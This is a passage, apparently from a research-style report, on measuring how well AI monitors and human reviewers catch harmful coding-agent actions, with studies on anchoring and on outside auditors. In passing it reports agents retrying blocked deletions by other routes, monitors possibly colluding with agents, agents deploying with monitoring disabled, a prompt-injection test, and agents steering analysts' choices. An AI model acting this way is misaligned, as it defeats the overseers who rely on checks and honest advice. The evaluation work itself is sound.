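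Trends in the release rate have the same problem. If the rate falls from 5% to 2% over a month, the monitor may have improved, or people may have stopped reviewing the actions it blocks. To tell which happened, experimenters need reference labels for the blocked actions, including those that people didn't release.

### What 96 releases are worth

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the monitor blocked 18 of the 20 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. Suppose people review these 118 blocked actions and release 90 harmless ones and 6 harmful ones.

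| | Monitor alone | After releases |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 18 | 12 |
| Harmful, let through | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless, blocked | 100 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | about 1% | about 0.1% |

People released 90% of the harmless blocked actions and a third of the harmful ones. These rates are more informative than the share of releases that were right, which was about 94% (90 of 96). Most of the blocked actions were harmless, so someone who released 96 of them at random would be right about 85% of the time.

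If each false block costs $5, as in the earlier cost example, the releases save 90 × $5 = $450. They also let through six more harmful actions, so they pay only if a released harm costs less than $450 ÷ 6 = $75. In general,

break-even loss = cost of a false block × (harmless actions released ÷ harmful actions released).

This leaves out the time people spend reviewing. At a minute per blocked action and $60 an hour, reading all 118 costs $118, which lowers the break-even loss to about $55. If each harmful action released cost $9,500, the six released would do $57,000 of damage to save $450. At that loss, people would have to release at least 1,900 harmless actions for every harmful one to break even, even without counting their time.

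An organisation could require a second person to agree to each release. If the second person released the same share of each kind of action, independently of the first, 81 harmless and 2 harmful actions would go ahead. Sensitivity would be 80%, and the break-even loss would rise to about $200 before counting anyone's time. In practice the two people would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

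Overrides that stop an action the monitor passed cost more to find than overrides that release a blocked one. The monitor passed 9,882 actions, only 2 of them harmful, and having people read them all at a minute each would cost $9,882. If the reviewers stopped 1 harmful and 30 harmless actions, the false blocks would add $150, so preventing one harm would cost about $10,000. If they read only the 500 passed actions that the monitor rated riskiest, and stopped the same harmful action and 2 harmless ones, the total would be $510. Whether this shorter review catches the harmful action depends on how well the monitor ranks the actions it passes by risk.

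### Three arrangements to compare

To find out whether overrides help, experimenters have to compare people alone, the monitor alone, and people with the monitor. Leaving one out can produce a true but misleading result. Suppose people working alone would have blocked 10 of the 20 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, and with the monitor they block 12 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A study that compared only these two arrangements would correctly conclude that the monitor helps people. But the monitor alone blocks 18 of the harmful actions, so it is the better choice whenever a missed harm costs more than $75.

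*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a synthesis of earlier experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In most of the recent research it covers, AI helped people make decisions, as a monitor does when it shows a reviewer its verdict. The average doesn't predict the result for any particular monitor, but it is a good reason to measure the reviewer alone, the monitor alone, and the two together.

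### Comparing decisions when some outcomes stay hidden

Comparing the three is difficult because the decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. If a judge sets bail for a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released without it. Likewise, nobody learns what an agent's blocked command would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

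*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much researchers can still learn from an experiment. For each case, software randomly shows or hides the AI's recommendation and records it either way. The human decision-maker always makes the final decision. The experiment also has to be single-blind, so that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human's decision. In the paper's trial, this means the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation.

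Suppose that an organisation applies this design to an agent's actions, with 10,000 in each arm.

| | People alone | People shown the monitor's verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, harm followed | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Allowed, no harm followed | 9,888 | 9,936 | +48 |
| Blocked | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Blocked although harmless | unknown | unknown | −48 |

The experimenters can count missed harms directly because those actions went ahead. They can't count false blocks, but they can work out the difference between the arms. Random assignment makes the total number of harmless actions the same in both arms, apart from chance. Every harmless action was either allowed or blocked. If people who saw the monitor's verdict allowed 48 more harmless actions, they must have blocked 48 fewer. As an equation,

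change in false blocks = harmless actions allowed without the verdict − harmless actions allowed with it.

The 2025 article prints this step with the right-hand side reversed, though its final theorem has the correct sign.

The sensitivity of each arrangement remains unknown. If each arm contained 20 harmful actions, people alone would have caught 8 (40%) and people with the monitor 6 (30%). If each contained only 16, they would have caught 4 (25%) and 2 (12.5%). In both cases, the arms differ by 2 misses and 48 false blocks.

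To weigh the two kinds of error, Ben-Michael and colleagues use

risk = missed harms + ℓ × false blocks

where each kind of error is a share of all cases, and ℓ is the cost of a false block relative to a missed harm. In the example, showing the verdict changes the number of weighted errors by 2 − 48ℓ. It therefore helps if a missed harm costs less than 24 false blocks, or $120 at $5 each. Chance matters a great deal here, because with 12 misses in one arm and 14 in the other, the true difference could easily be ten in either direction.

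No arm of this experiment lets the monitor decide alone, so its performance has to be inferred by comparing its recorded verdicts with people's decisions. Cases where the two agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. Where people allowed an action that the monitor would have blocked, the outcome shows which was right. Among the disagreements, the outcome is missing only where people blocked an action that the monitor would have allowed.

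Suppose the monitor would have blocked 9 of the 12 harmful actions that people working alone allowed, and would have allowed 60 of the 100 actions that those people blocked. Anywhere from 0 to 60 of those 60 actions could have been harmful, so the monitor alone could have missed anywhere from 9 fewer harmful actions than people to 51 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest range consistent with the data from both arms. The range tends to be narrow when people and the AI mostly agree.

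The method can also evaluate an AI system that was not part of the experiment, as long as analysts can compute its verdict for every case. So a developer could compare a new version of a monitor with the people in an old trial, although the result would again be a range.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The AI was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

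The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, and had an even chance of receiving it in each. The preprint of the article, also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision. The following rates of disagreement can be calculated from those counts.

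| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The top row corresponds to releases and the middle row to stops. In the top row, the judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 48% of cases when it was shown and 57% when it was hidden, so seeing it had some influence even though the judge still overrode it almost half the time. Overall, showing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Experimenters can measure a monitor's influence on reviewers in the same way, by comparing the override rate when reviewers see its verdict with the disagreement rate when they don't.

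Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation increased agreement with it but had no significant effect on the share of wrong decisions, missed risks or unnecessary bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analysed the cases separately by what the PSA had recommended, and concluded that the judge did not necessarily override its recommendations correctly.

Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions, and its rate of missed risks was generally not significantly different. For new crimes, the data favour the judge alone over the PSA alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. For new violent crimes, the threshold in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint is only 0.35. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the PSA. For new crimes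 and missed court dates, the comparison remained ambiguous when missed risks counted much more heavily than unnecessary bail.

They also looked for a rule about when to show the recommendation. The best rule showed it only for people who had relatively high scores for both missed court dates and new crimes, as well as a warning for violent crime. It would have lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

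Ben-Michael and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 decide the same cases, and it too imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. This is weak evidence about current monitors, because Llama 3 is an old model and was given only the facts used by the PSA, whereas the judge was at the hearing. The whole analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

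### Using the method for agents' actions

Each of the conditions that make this comparison valid has a counterpart in output review.

| Condition | In output review | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Random provision | Software decides at random whether a reviewer sees the monitor's verdict | Reviewers look the verdict up, or guess it because only flagged cases reach them |
| Some chance of either condition | Every case could come with or without the verdict | A rule always shows the verdict for the most severe flags |
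| Single blinding | The agent can't tell whether the reviewer saw the verdict | The reviewer copies the monitor's explanation into a rejection |
| No spillover | A decision doesn't depend on which earlier cases came with a verdict | Reviewers learn from earlier verdicts, or one decision changes the agent's next action |
| Visible outcomes | Someone finds out whether an allowed action did harm | A password leaks and nobody notices |

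Single blinding matters because agents respond to explanations. An agent told that a command would delete a colleague's work may choose a safer plan, while an agent given a bare refusal may try the same deletion another way. If reviewers can pass on the monitor's explanation in only one arm, the experiment will measure the explanation's effect on the agent as well as the verdict's effect on the reviewer. Software can prevent this by sending the agent the same neutral message after every rejection.

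Spillover is probably the hardest problem to avoid. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to limit it, but the actions in a coding agent's session depend on one another. Assigning whole sessions or reviewers to an arm helps, for the reasons given earlier. A reviewer who switches between arms may also learn which commands the monitor flags and apply that knowledge when its verdict is hidden, which would make the monitor's influence look smaller.

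Outcomes are also harder to observe than in the court trial, where records could show whether someone missed a court date. If only half the harm from allowed actions is discovered, the two extra misses in the example will be counted as one. Checking a random sample of the actions that seemed harmless would help correct this undercount.

Experimenters can often find out what a blocked command would have done by running it on a copy of the project, as described earlier, whereas courts cannot observe how an arrested person would have behaved under a different bail decision. If experimenters ran the 60 actions in the example that people blocked and the monitor would have allowed, they could replace the range of 9 fewer to 51 more missed harms with a single estimate.

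Even then, the method counts only what would have happened if the person had allowed the action. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what happens under the alternative. Bail might fail to prevent a crime, and blocking a deletion does little good if the agent carries it out by another route.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

A monitor's verdict can influence people before they form their own judgement, which psychologists call anchoring. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a closely related effect, in which AI agents influenced the choices of analysts working with them. According to Mediafax's Romanian-language article *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what.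 Fifty worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and 11 chose to work without an AI agent.

The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option their agent would argue for. The agents had instructions not to misrepresent the data and to change position if the evidence went against them.

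The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If the agent's influence was equally strong for both options, analysts picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it didn't, a difference of 72 percentage points. Obozrevatel's Russian-language article *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that analysts agreed with the agent 92% of the time on the measure of productivity, 90% on how to weight the data, 82% on the method of comparison and 81% on which farms to include.

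Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 6% is a baseline, since some people change their minds anyway. Because whether the agent disagreed was decided at random, the 54-point gap is good evidence that its position caused the additional changes.

The analysts often didn't acknowledge this influence. Mediafax reports that 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% said the arguments came from the AI. In a final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own judgement than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had the others. Asking reviewers whether a monitor swayed them is therefore unlikely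 to reveal much, and a well-argued reason for upholding its verdict doesn't show that they judged the case independently.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's Italian-language article *Studio Anthropic* reports p-values for this effect of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis. Both come from one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the calculated results and success threshold that the analysts had in front of them. A written standard might similarly protect reviewers from a monitor's influence, though the experiment didn't test that.

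All the options were defensible, so these results don't show that analysts accepted the AI's mistakes. As TecnoAndroid points out, following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. A monitor's verdict on a dangerous command, by contrast, is often either right or wrong. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and studied only one task, so the influence in ordinary work may be smaller. The agents did much of the analysis and argued their case as they went, which probably gave them more influence than a brief "blocked" message would have.

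The analysts who used AI also finished sooner, with a median of 65 minutes versus 90. Three of the 50 made a serious error, compared with six of the 11 who worked without AI. However, Mediafax notes that those 11 had chosen to work without it and had less experience on average, so the experiment can't separate the agent's effect from differences between the analysts.

In another study covered by TecnoAndroid, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro did test the influence of wrong answers. In five experiments, they gave 3,132 people hard questions along with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's confidence in their answers nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Because the suggestions were wrong, the study shows how much damage bad advice can do, but not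 whether people would benefit from a mix of good and bad advice.

Expertise may help reviewers judge independently, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who thought aloud as they analysed data with an agent. The experts questioned its output, while the novices pasted and accepted what it gave them. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment were also experienced, yet they mostly ended up with the option the agent favoured. Experimenters should therefore record each reviewer's experience without assuming that experienced reviewers judge independently.

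### Asking for the person's judgement first

The most direct way to measure anchoring is to have the reviewer judge a case before seeing the monitor's verdict and again afterwards. Together with the monitor's recorded verdict, these two judgments give results for the reviewer alone, the reviewer with the monitor, and the monitor alone on the same case.

They also show whether people change their minds at the right times. Suppose that a reviewer and a monitor disagree on 200 cases, and that the monitor is right in 120 of them and the reviewer in the other 80. If the reviewer switches to the monitor's verdict 60% of the time, whether or not the monitor is right, the final answer will be correct in 72 + 32 = 104 cases. That is better than the reviewer's 80 but worse than the monitor's 120. If the reviewer instead switches in 80% of the cases where the monitor is right and only 20% of those where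 it is wrong, the final answer will be correct in 96 + 64 = 160 cases, more than either would get right alone. Experimenters should therefore report both how often people switch to a correct verdict and how often they switch to an incorrect one.

But asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the verdict can change their final decision. Some will think harder, and others will defend the answer they have already given. Anthropic's researchers suggest asking for the expert's opinion first to reduce the agent's influence. If that works, an experiment that asks every reviewer to judge first will underestimate anchoring in normal use.

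Experimenters can measure how a monitor's verdict affects reviewers' decisions by randomly assigning cases to three groups. In the first, reviewers never see the verdict. In the second, they see it from the start, as they would in normal use. In the third, they judge the case, see the verdict and then decide again. Comparing the first and second groups measures the effect of showing the verdict. Comparing the final decisions in the second and third groups measures the effect of asking for a judgement first. Experimenters should record review time in each group, since a second decision adds work.

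Hiding the monitor's verdict is risky because a reviewer may allow a dangerous action that the monitor would have blocked. For the most severe cases, the organisation can keep the block in force, leave them out of the randomised comparison, and test them separately with planted cases.

Planted cases can also include a deliberately wrong verdict. A reviewer might see "allow" beside a command that appears to delete a colleague's work, or "block" beside a deletion that everyone had agreed to. Other reviewers, chosen at random, would see the same cases with the correct verdict. The difference between the two groups' decisions would measure how much the verdict alone changes people's judgement on cases with a right answer, which Anthropic's experiment lacked. Wrong verdicts should be rare, or reviewers will learn to distrust a monitor that is normally more accurate.

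For ordinary cases, independent reviewers should label a random sample of overridden and accepted verdicts without knowing which are which. Auditing only the 96 releases in the example would reveal the 6 harmful ones but not the 10 harmless actions that people left blocked. Labelling all 118 blocked actions at five minutes each would take about ten hours. Reviewers should label a random sample of the thousands of passed actions, as described earlier.

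Accepted verdicts need checking too, because even unanimous verdicts can be wrong. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical tasks, three language models judged 60 pieces of the agents' work and all agreed on 34. Those unanimous verdicts matched the majority view of human experts only 88% of the time. Accepting them and sending the rest to experts would roughly halve the experts' reading, but about one in eight of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. According to the paper, that level of agreement is good enough for sorting cases but not for estimating an overall rate. A reviewer who has already seen the monitor's verdict is even less independent of it than one model is of another, so the reviewer's agreement with the monitor needs at least as much checking.

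The audit can also help reviewers make better overrides. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), learning the correct answer after each case can help people assess both their own accuracy and the AI's. In live use, however, reviewers mostly see what happens after they release an action, not what would have happened if they had released the actions they left blocked. In the example, 90 of their 96 releases would turn out well, so they could conclude that the monitor is too cautious and release more. Reviewers should therefore receive the audit's labels for both releases and upheld blocks. Because this feedback can change how they judge later cases, experimenters should give it after the main comparison or test it in a separate arm.

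## Keeping the comparison valid and reporting it

A live comparison can take months, and coding agents change faster than that. Anthropic's August 2026 report on auto mode includes a test in which Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read, running 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. According to a footnote, the test used software from 17 July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review "last week", which could change the results. The 5.83% figure may therefore have been out of date when Anthropic published it.

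The agent's version can matter more than the monitor's. With permission checks switched off, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against the Claude models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and most of the gap between the two products comes from the agents. If an organisation switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to a Claude model halfway through a trial, harm could fall sharply regardless of who or what reviewed the actions.

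### What changes during a trial

| What changes | What to log for each case | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Model, software version and settings | Give both arms the same version on the same day |
| The monitor | Model, instructions and the information it receives | Freeze it, or report each version separately |
| Instructions | Users' permission rules, company settings and the labellers' standard | Keep dated copies and change both arms together |
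| The traffic | Type of task and type of user | Report results by type, weighted to a fixed mix |
| The human reviewers | Experience, training and cases already judged | Plant cases at a steady rate throughout |

Identifying a version of the monitor requires more than the name of its model. Anthropic now shows its monitor whether a project contains unsaved work before it judges a command that could discard that work. The same model with the same rules could therefore reach a different verdict on the same command than it would have before this change.

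A setting can also switch off a monitor without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flags. In an experiment, the same fault would look like a period with no harmful cases. Experimenters can guard against this by sending a known harmful test case through the monitor every hour and checking that the monitor flags it.

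Pooling results from different versions of a monitor can hide how each version compares with people. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful cases before an update and 96 of 100 after it, while people catch 85 of 100 in both periods. The pooled result is 88% for the monitor and 85% for people, although the old version was worse than people and the new one is much better. Freezing the monitor avoids this, but leaving a known security hole open for the sake of a trial would be irresponsible. The organisation can instead let the new version make the decisions and keep running the old one on the same cases without acting on its output. It can also run the new version on stored cases from before the update. This does not work with people, who may remember the cases and have learned from them.

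When a change affects everyone, the comparison needs concurrent controls, which are cases the other arm handles in the same weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing the company's riskier training environments for several weeks, adding a classifier to them, and extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Comparing the number of flags before and after these changes could not separate the effect of the new classifier from the effects of safer work and wider coverage.

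A randomised comparison stays fair when the traffic changes, but its result may not apply to the new traffic. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that its August data covered only Claude Code. A miss rate measured on programmers' commands is weak evidence of the miss rate for other kinds of agent, such as one that answers email.

Human reviewers may improve with practice or get worse with fatigue, and experienced ones may leave. Experimenters can track these changes by planting a mix of cases from the first week and new cases of similar difficulty. If reviewers improve only on the old cases, they probably recognise them. Labellers change too, so experimenters need to renew the reference labels regularly.

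### Continuing the comparison after adoption

If an organisation gives everyone the monitor, it can no longer tell whether the monitor does better than people. It can keep a comparison by leaving a random 5% of users on manual approval and replacing them with others every few months.

Suppose these users and the rest together produce 2,000 harmful actions in a year, 100 of them in the small group. If the monitor and the users catch similar shares, the comparison is about as precise as one with 190 harmful actions in each arm. That is roughly enough to detect a difference between 80% and 90% sensitivity, but at a base rate of 0.2%, it takes a million actions to yield 2,000 harmful ones.

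Planted cases can reveal a decline sooner. Experimenters need about 86 planted cases, or just over four weeks at 20 a week, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. This assumes they test the results once. If they test them every week and act on the first apparent decline, they will raise many false alarms.

### Looking at the results too often

Suppose a monitor and human reviewers are equally good. Experimenters who test for a difference once, using the usual 5% threshold, have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with 20 about 25%. Luck will put one side ahead for a while, and each test is another chance to stop at such a moment. Extending a trial by a week because the results are disappointing also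 raises the chance of a false finding.

A sequential boundary prevents this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. Suppose that experimenters plant harmful cases and count only those that exactly one side caught. They plan to collect 500 and to look after every 100. Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common choice in medical trials, they stop if either side's lead reaches

2.04 × √N

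where N is the planned total and 2.04 is the constant for five evenly spaced looks. With N = 500, the required lead is 46 cases at every look.

| Cases that only one side caught | Lead needed in an ordinary test | Lead needed with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 46 |
| 200 | 28 | 46 |
| 300 | 34 | 46 |
| 400 | 40 | 46 |
| 500 | 44 | 46 |

A score of 60 to 40 at the first look would pass an ordinary test, but 100 cases later it might be 108 to 92. With the boundary, the experimenters would stop at the first look only if the score were at least 73 to 27. This keeps the total risk of a false conclusion at about 5%, but raises the lead needed at the final look from 44 to 46. If the same few reviewers judge many of the cases, the lead must be larger, because their verdicts aren't independent. A trial that stops early also tends to exaggerate the difference, since it stops when one side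 is unusually far ahead.

An error budget is more flexible because it doesn't require evenly spaced looks. The experimenters divide the 5% among the looks in advance, for instance into 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. At the first look, they declare a difference only if the p-value is below 0.001, and at the last only if it is below 0.03. The total risk of a false positive cannot exceed 5%, whatever the timing, as long as the results so far don't influence when the experimenters look.

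Reporting by version creates the same problem. Five versions and two outcomes make ten tests. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 40%. The experimenters should name one main comparison before the trial and treat the others as descriptive.

### When to stop for safety

An organisation shouldn't wait for results to cross a sequential boundary before pausing for safety, because a needless pause usually does far less harm than another serious loss. Suppose it normally has one serious loss per 100,000 actions. Three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of batches of that size, and four or more in about 2%. The organisation might reasonably pause at three. For the worst kinds of harm, such as losing a customer database, one case should be enough to justify a pause.

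The trial should also stop if logging fails or if nobody is available to respond to flags, since serious harm could then go unnoticed. Someone outside the project should see the results for each arm and have the authority to stop the trial, because the team running it has reasons to continue.

The plan also has to include what replaces the stopped arm. Returning everyone to manual approval may make things worse, because Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands. Stopping the agents, or requiring approval from both the monitor and a person, is safer until someone finds the cause.

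### Testing people after monitors take over

Pistillo and colleagues argued in November 2026 that companies should keep testing human reviewers even when monitors do most of the reviewing. They use "handoff" to mean gradually delegating AI research to AI agents, including the review of other agents' work. To score how well humans detect flaws, they propose planting some, such as a code change with a backdoor, and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss.

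They give several reasons for the tests. Monitoring does not cover everything. OpenAI reports covering "most" deployment settings, and Anthropic's assessment concerns only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, or even collude with them. Human reviewers are then the final safeguard, but they may get worse at reviewing as they do less of it. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose contents only the regulator knows.

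However, the proposed score has a serious weakness as a measure of human ability, because a good monitor can hide poor reviewers. The miss rate is 5% if a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 seeded flaws and people catch none of the rest, but it is also 5% if the monitor catches 500 and people catch 450 of the rest. It is also unclear from the wording how to count a flaw that the monitor flags but nobody reads. To measure people's performance alone, experimenters have to send some planted cases directly to them and score those cases separately. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate detection in real use, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

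They propose a similar test for decisions that companies reserve for people, such as approving a large training run. Experimenters would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and measure how many of them people reject.

### What "less than 0.01%" counts

Pistillo and colleagues use Anthropic's figures to show how they reached their estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity gets a dedicated human safety review. The company reports that monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. The weekly total is therefore between 50 and 100 million transcripts, of which people read about 50, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. The 0.01% figure is at least 100 times higher, so for Anthropic it is a very cautious upper limit.

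For OpenAI, they give a range of 0.001% to 0.01% without showing the calculation. The figures OpenAI published in March would produce that range, since about 1,000 alerts are 0.01% of 10 million sessions and 0.001% of 100 million. But "tens of millions" of sessions is a vague denominator, many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own tests, and an alert doesn't prove that a person read the transcript.

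Both estimates count transcripts or sessions, so they don't show what share of individual actions or working hours people reviewed. They also leave out engineers who read an agent's code or watch it work. Pistillo and colleagues specify "dedicated human safety review" in their main text, but in their summary they write that people "review less than 0.01% of internal AI agent activity", which is a broader claim than the calculation supports.

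A tiny share also doesn't prove that oversight is poor, because reading 50 transcripts a week could be enough if the earlier automated steps reliably picked the right 50. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate either the summaries its reviewers receive or the human review itself, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 50 is enough.

### What to report

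GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticises this kind of gap. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person, and later filters can discard some of them. The losses add up quickly. Suppose that monitoring covers 95% of activity, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it sees, 60% of those flags survive the filters, and people escalate 80% of what they read. The whole process then catches

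0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 41%

of attacks, although the company could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90%.

GovAI recommends reporting coverage, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the two shares mean little otherwise. These recommendations concern offline monitoring, and they include no measure of false alarms. A report that compares monitors with people should therefore cover

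- the share of activity that each arm reviews, for each type of deployment
- the share of planted harmful cases that reach a person, and the share of those that the person escalates
- the delay from the harmful action to the flag, the reading and the stop
- who wrote the planted cases, and how closely they resemble real harm
- false positive rates for people as well as for the monitor
- overrides in each direction, and how many were right
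- costs, including reviewers' time, and who bore them
- every excluded user, case and period, with the reason
- versions, dates and the number of times anyone looked at the results
- who designed, paid for, ran and analysed the study, and who could delay or edit its publication.

Exclusions are easy to overlook. Suppose reviewers catch 720 of 1,000 planted cases and leave 100 unanswered. If the analysts drop the unanswered cases, the detection rate rises from 72% to 80%. Dropping them may be reasonable if the software crashed, but not if the reviewers ran out of time.

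### Who runs the test

Anthropic sells auto mode, designed most of the tests in its August report and wrote up the results. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may be true, but a developer can choose favourable tests, stop testing when the results look good or leave a poor result unpublished without readers knowing. If the developer filed its test plan with an outside organisation before the first case, readers could see such choices.

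Hiring outsiders helps with some of this. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not adjust its models to them. But Anthropic commissioned the test. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, so Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, tests monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it relevant experience but also an interest in companies doing more such testing.

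Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) lists four things Anthropic says outside evaluators need: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Six researchers from METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, a choice that regulators make in banking.

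Funding can also weaken independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

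Evaluators with inside access can find things that a developer's public report does not show. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* covers METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. METR compared the company's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of the computing power devoted to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

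Evaluators can at least state how much redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement would help readers of a monitor comparison, where a redacted sample size or list of excluded cases could change the conclusion.

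METR has no access to customer data, so it probably couldn't regrade the customer sessions behind Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4%. It could ask for the flagging rate in each mode, which Anthropic's comparison of those figures lacked and which reveals no customer's code. It could also plant its own cases in the work of Anthropic's employees, including the safety reviewers who read those 50 transcripts a week.
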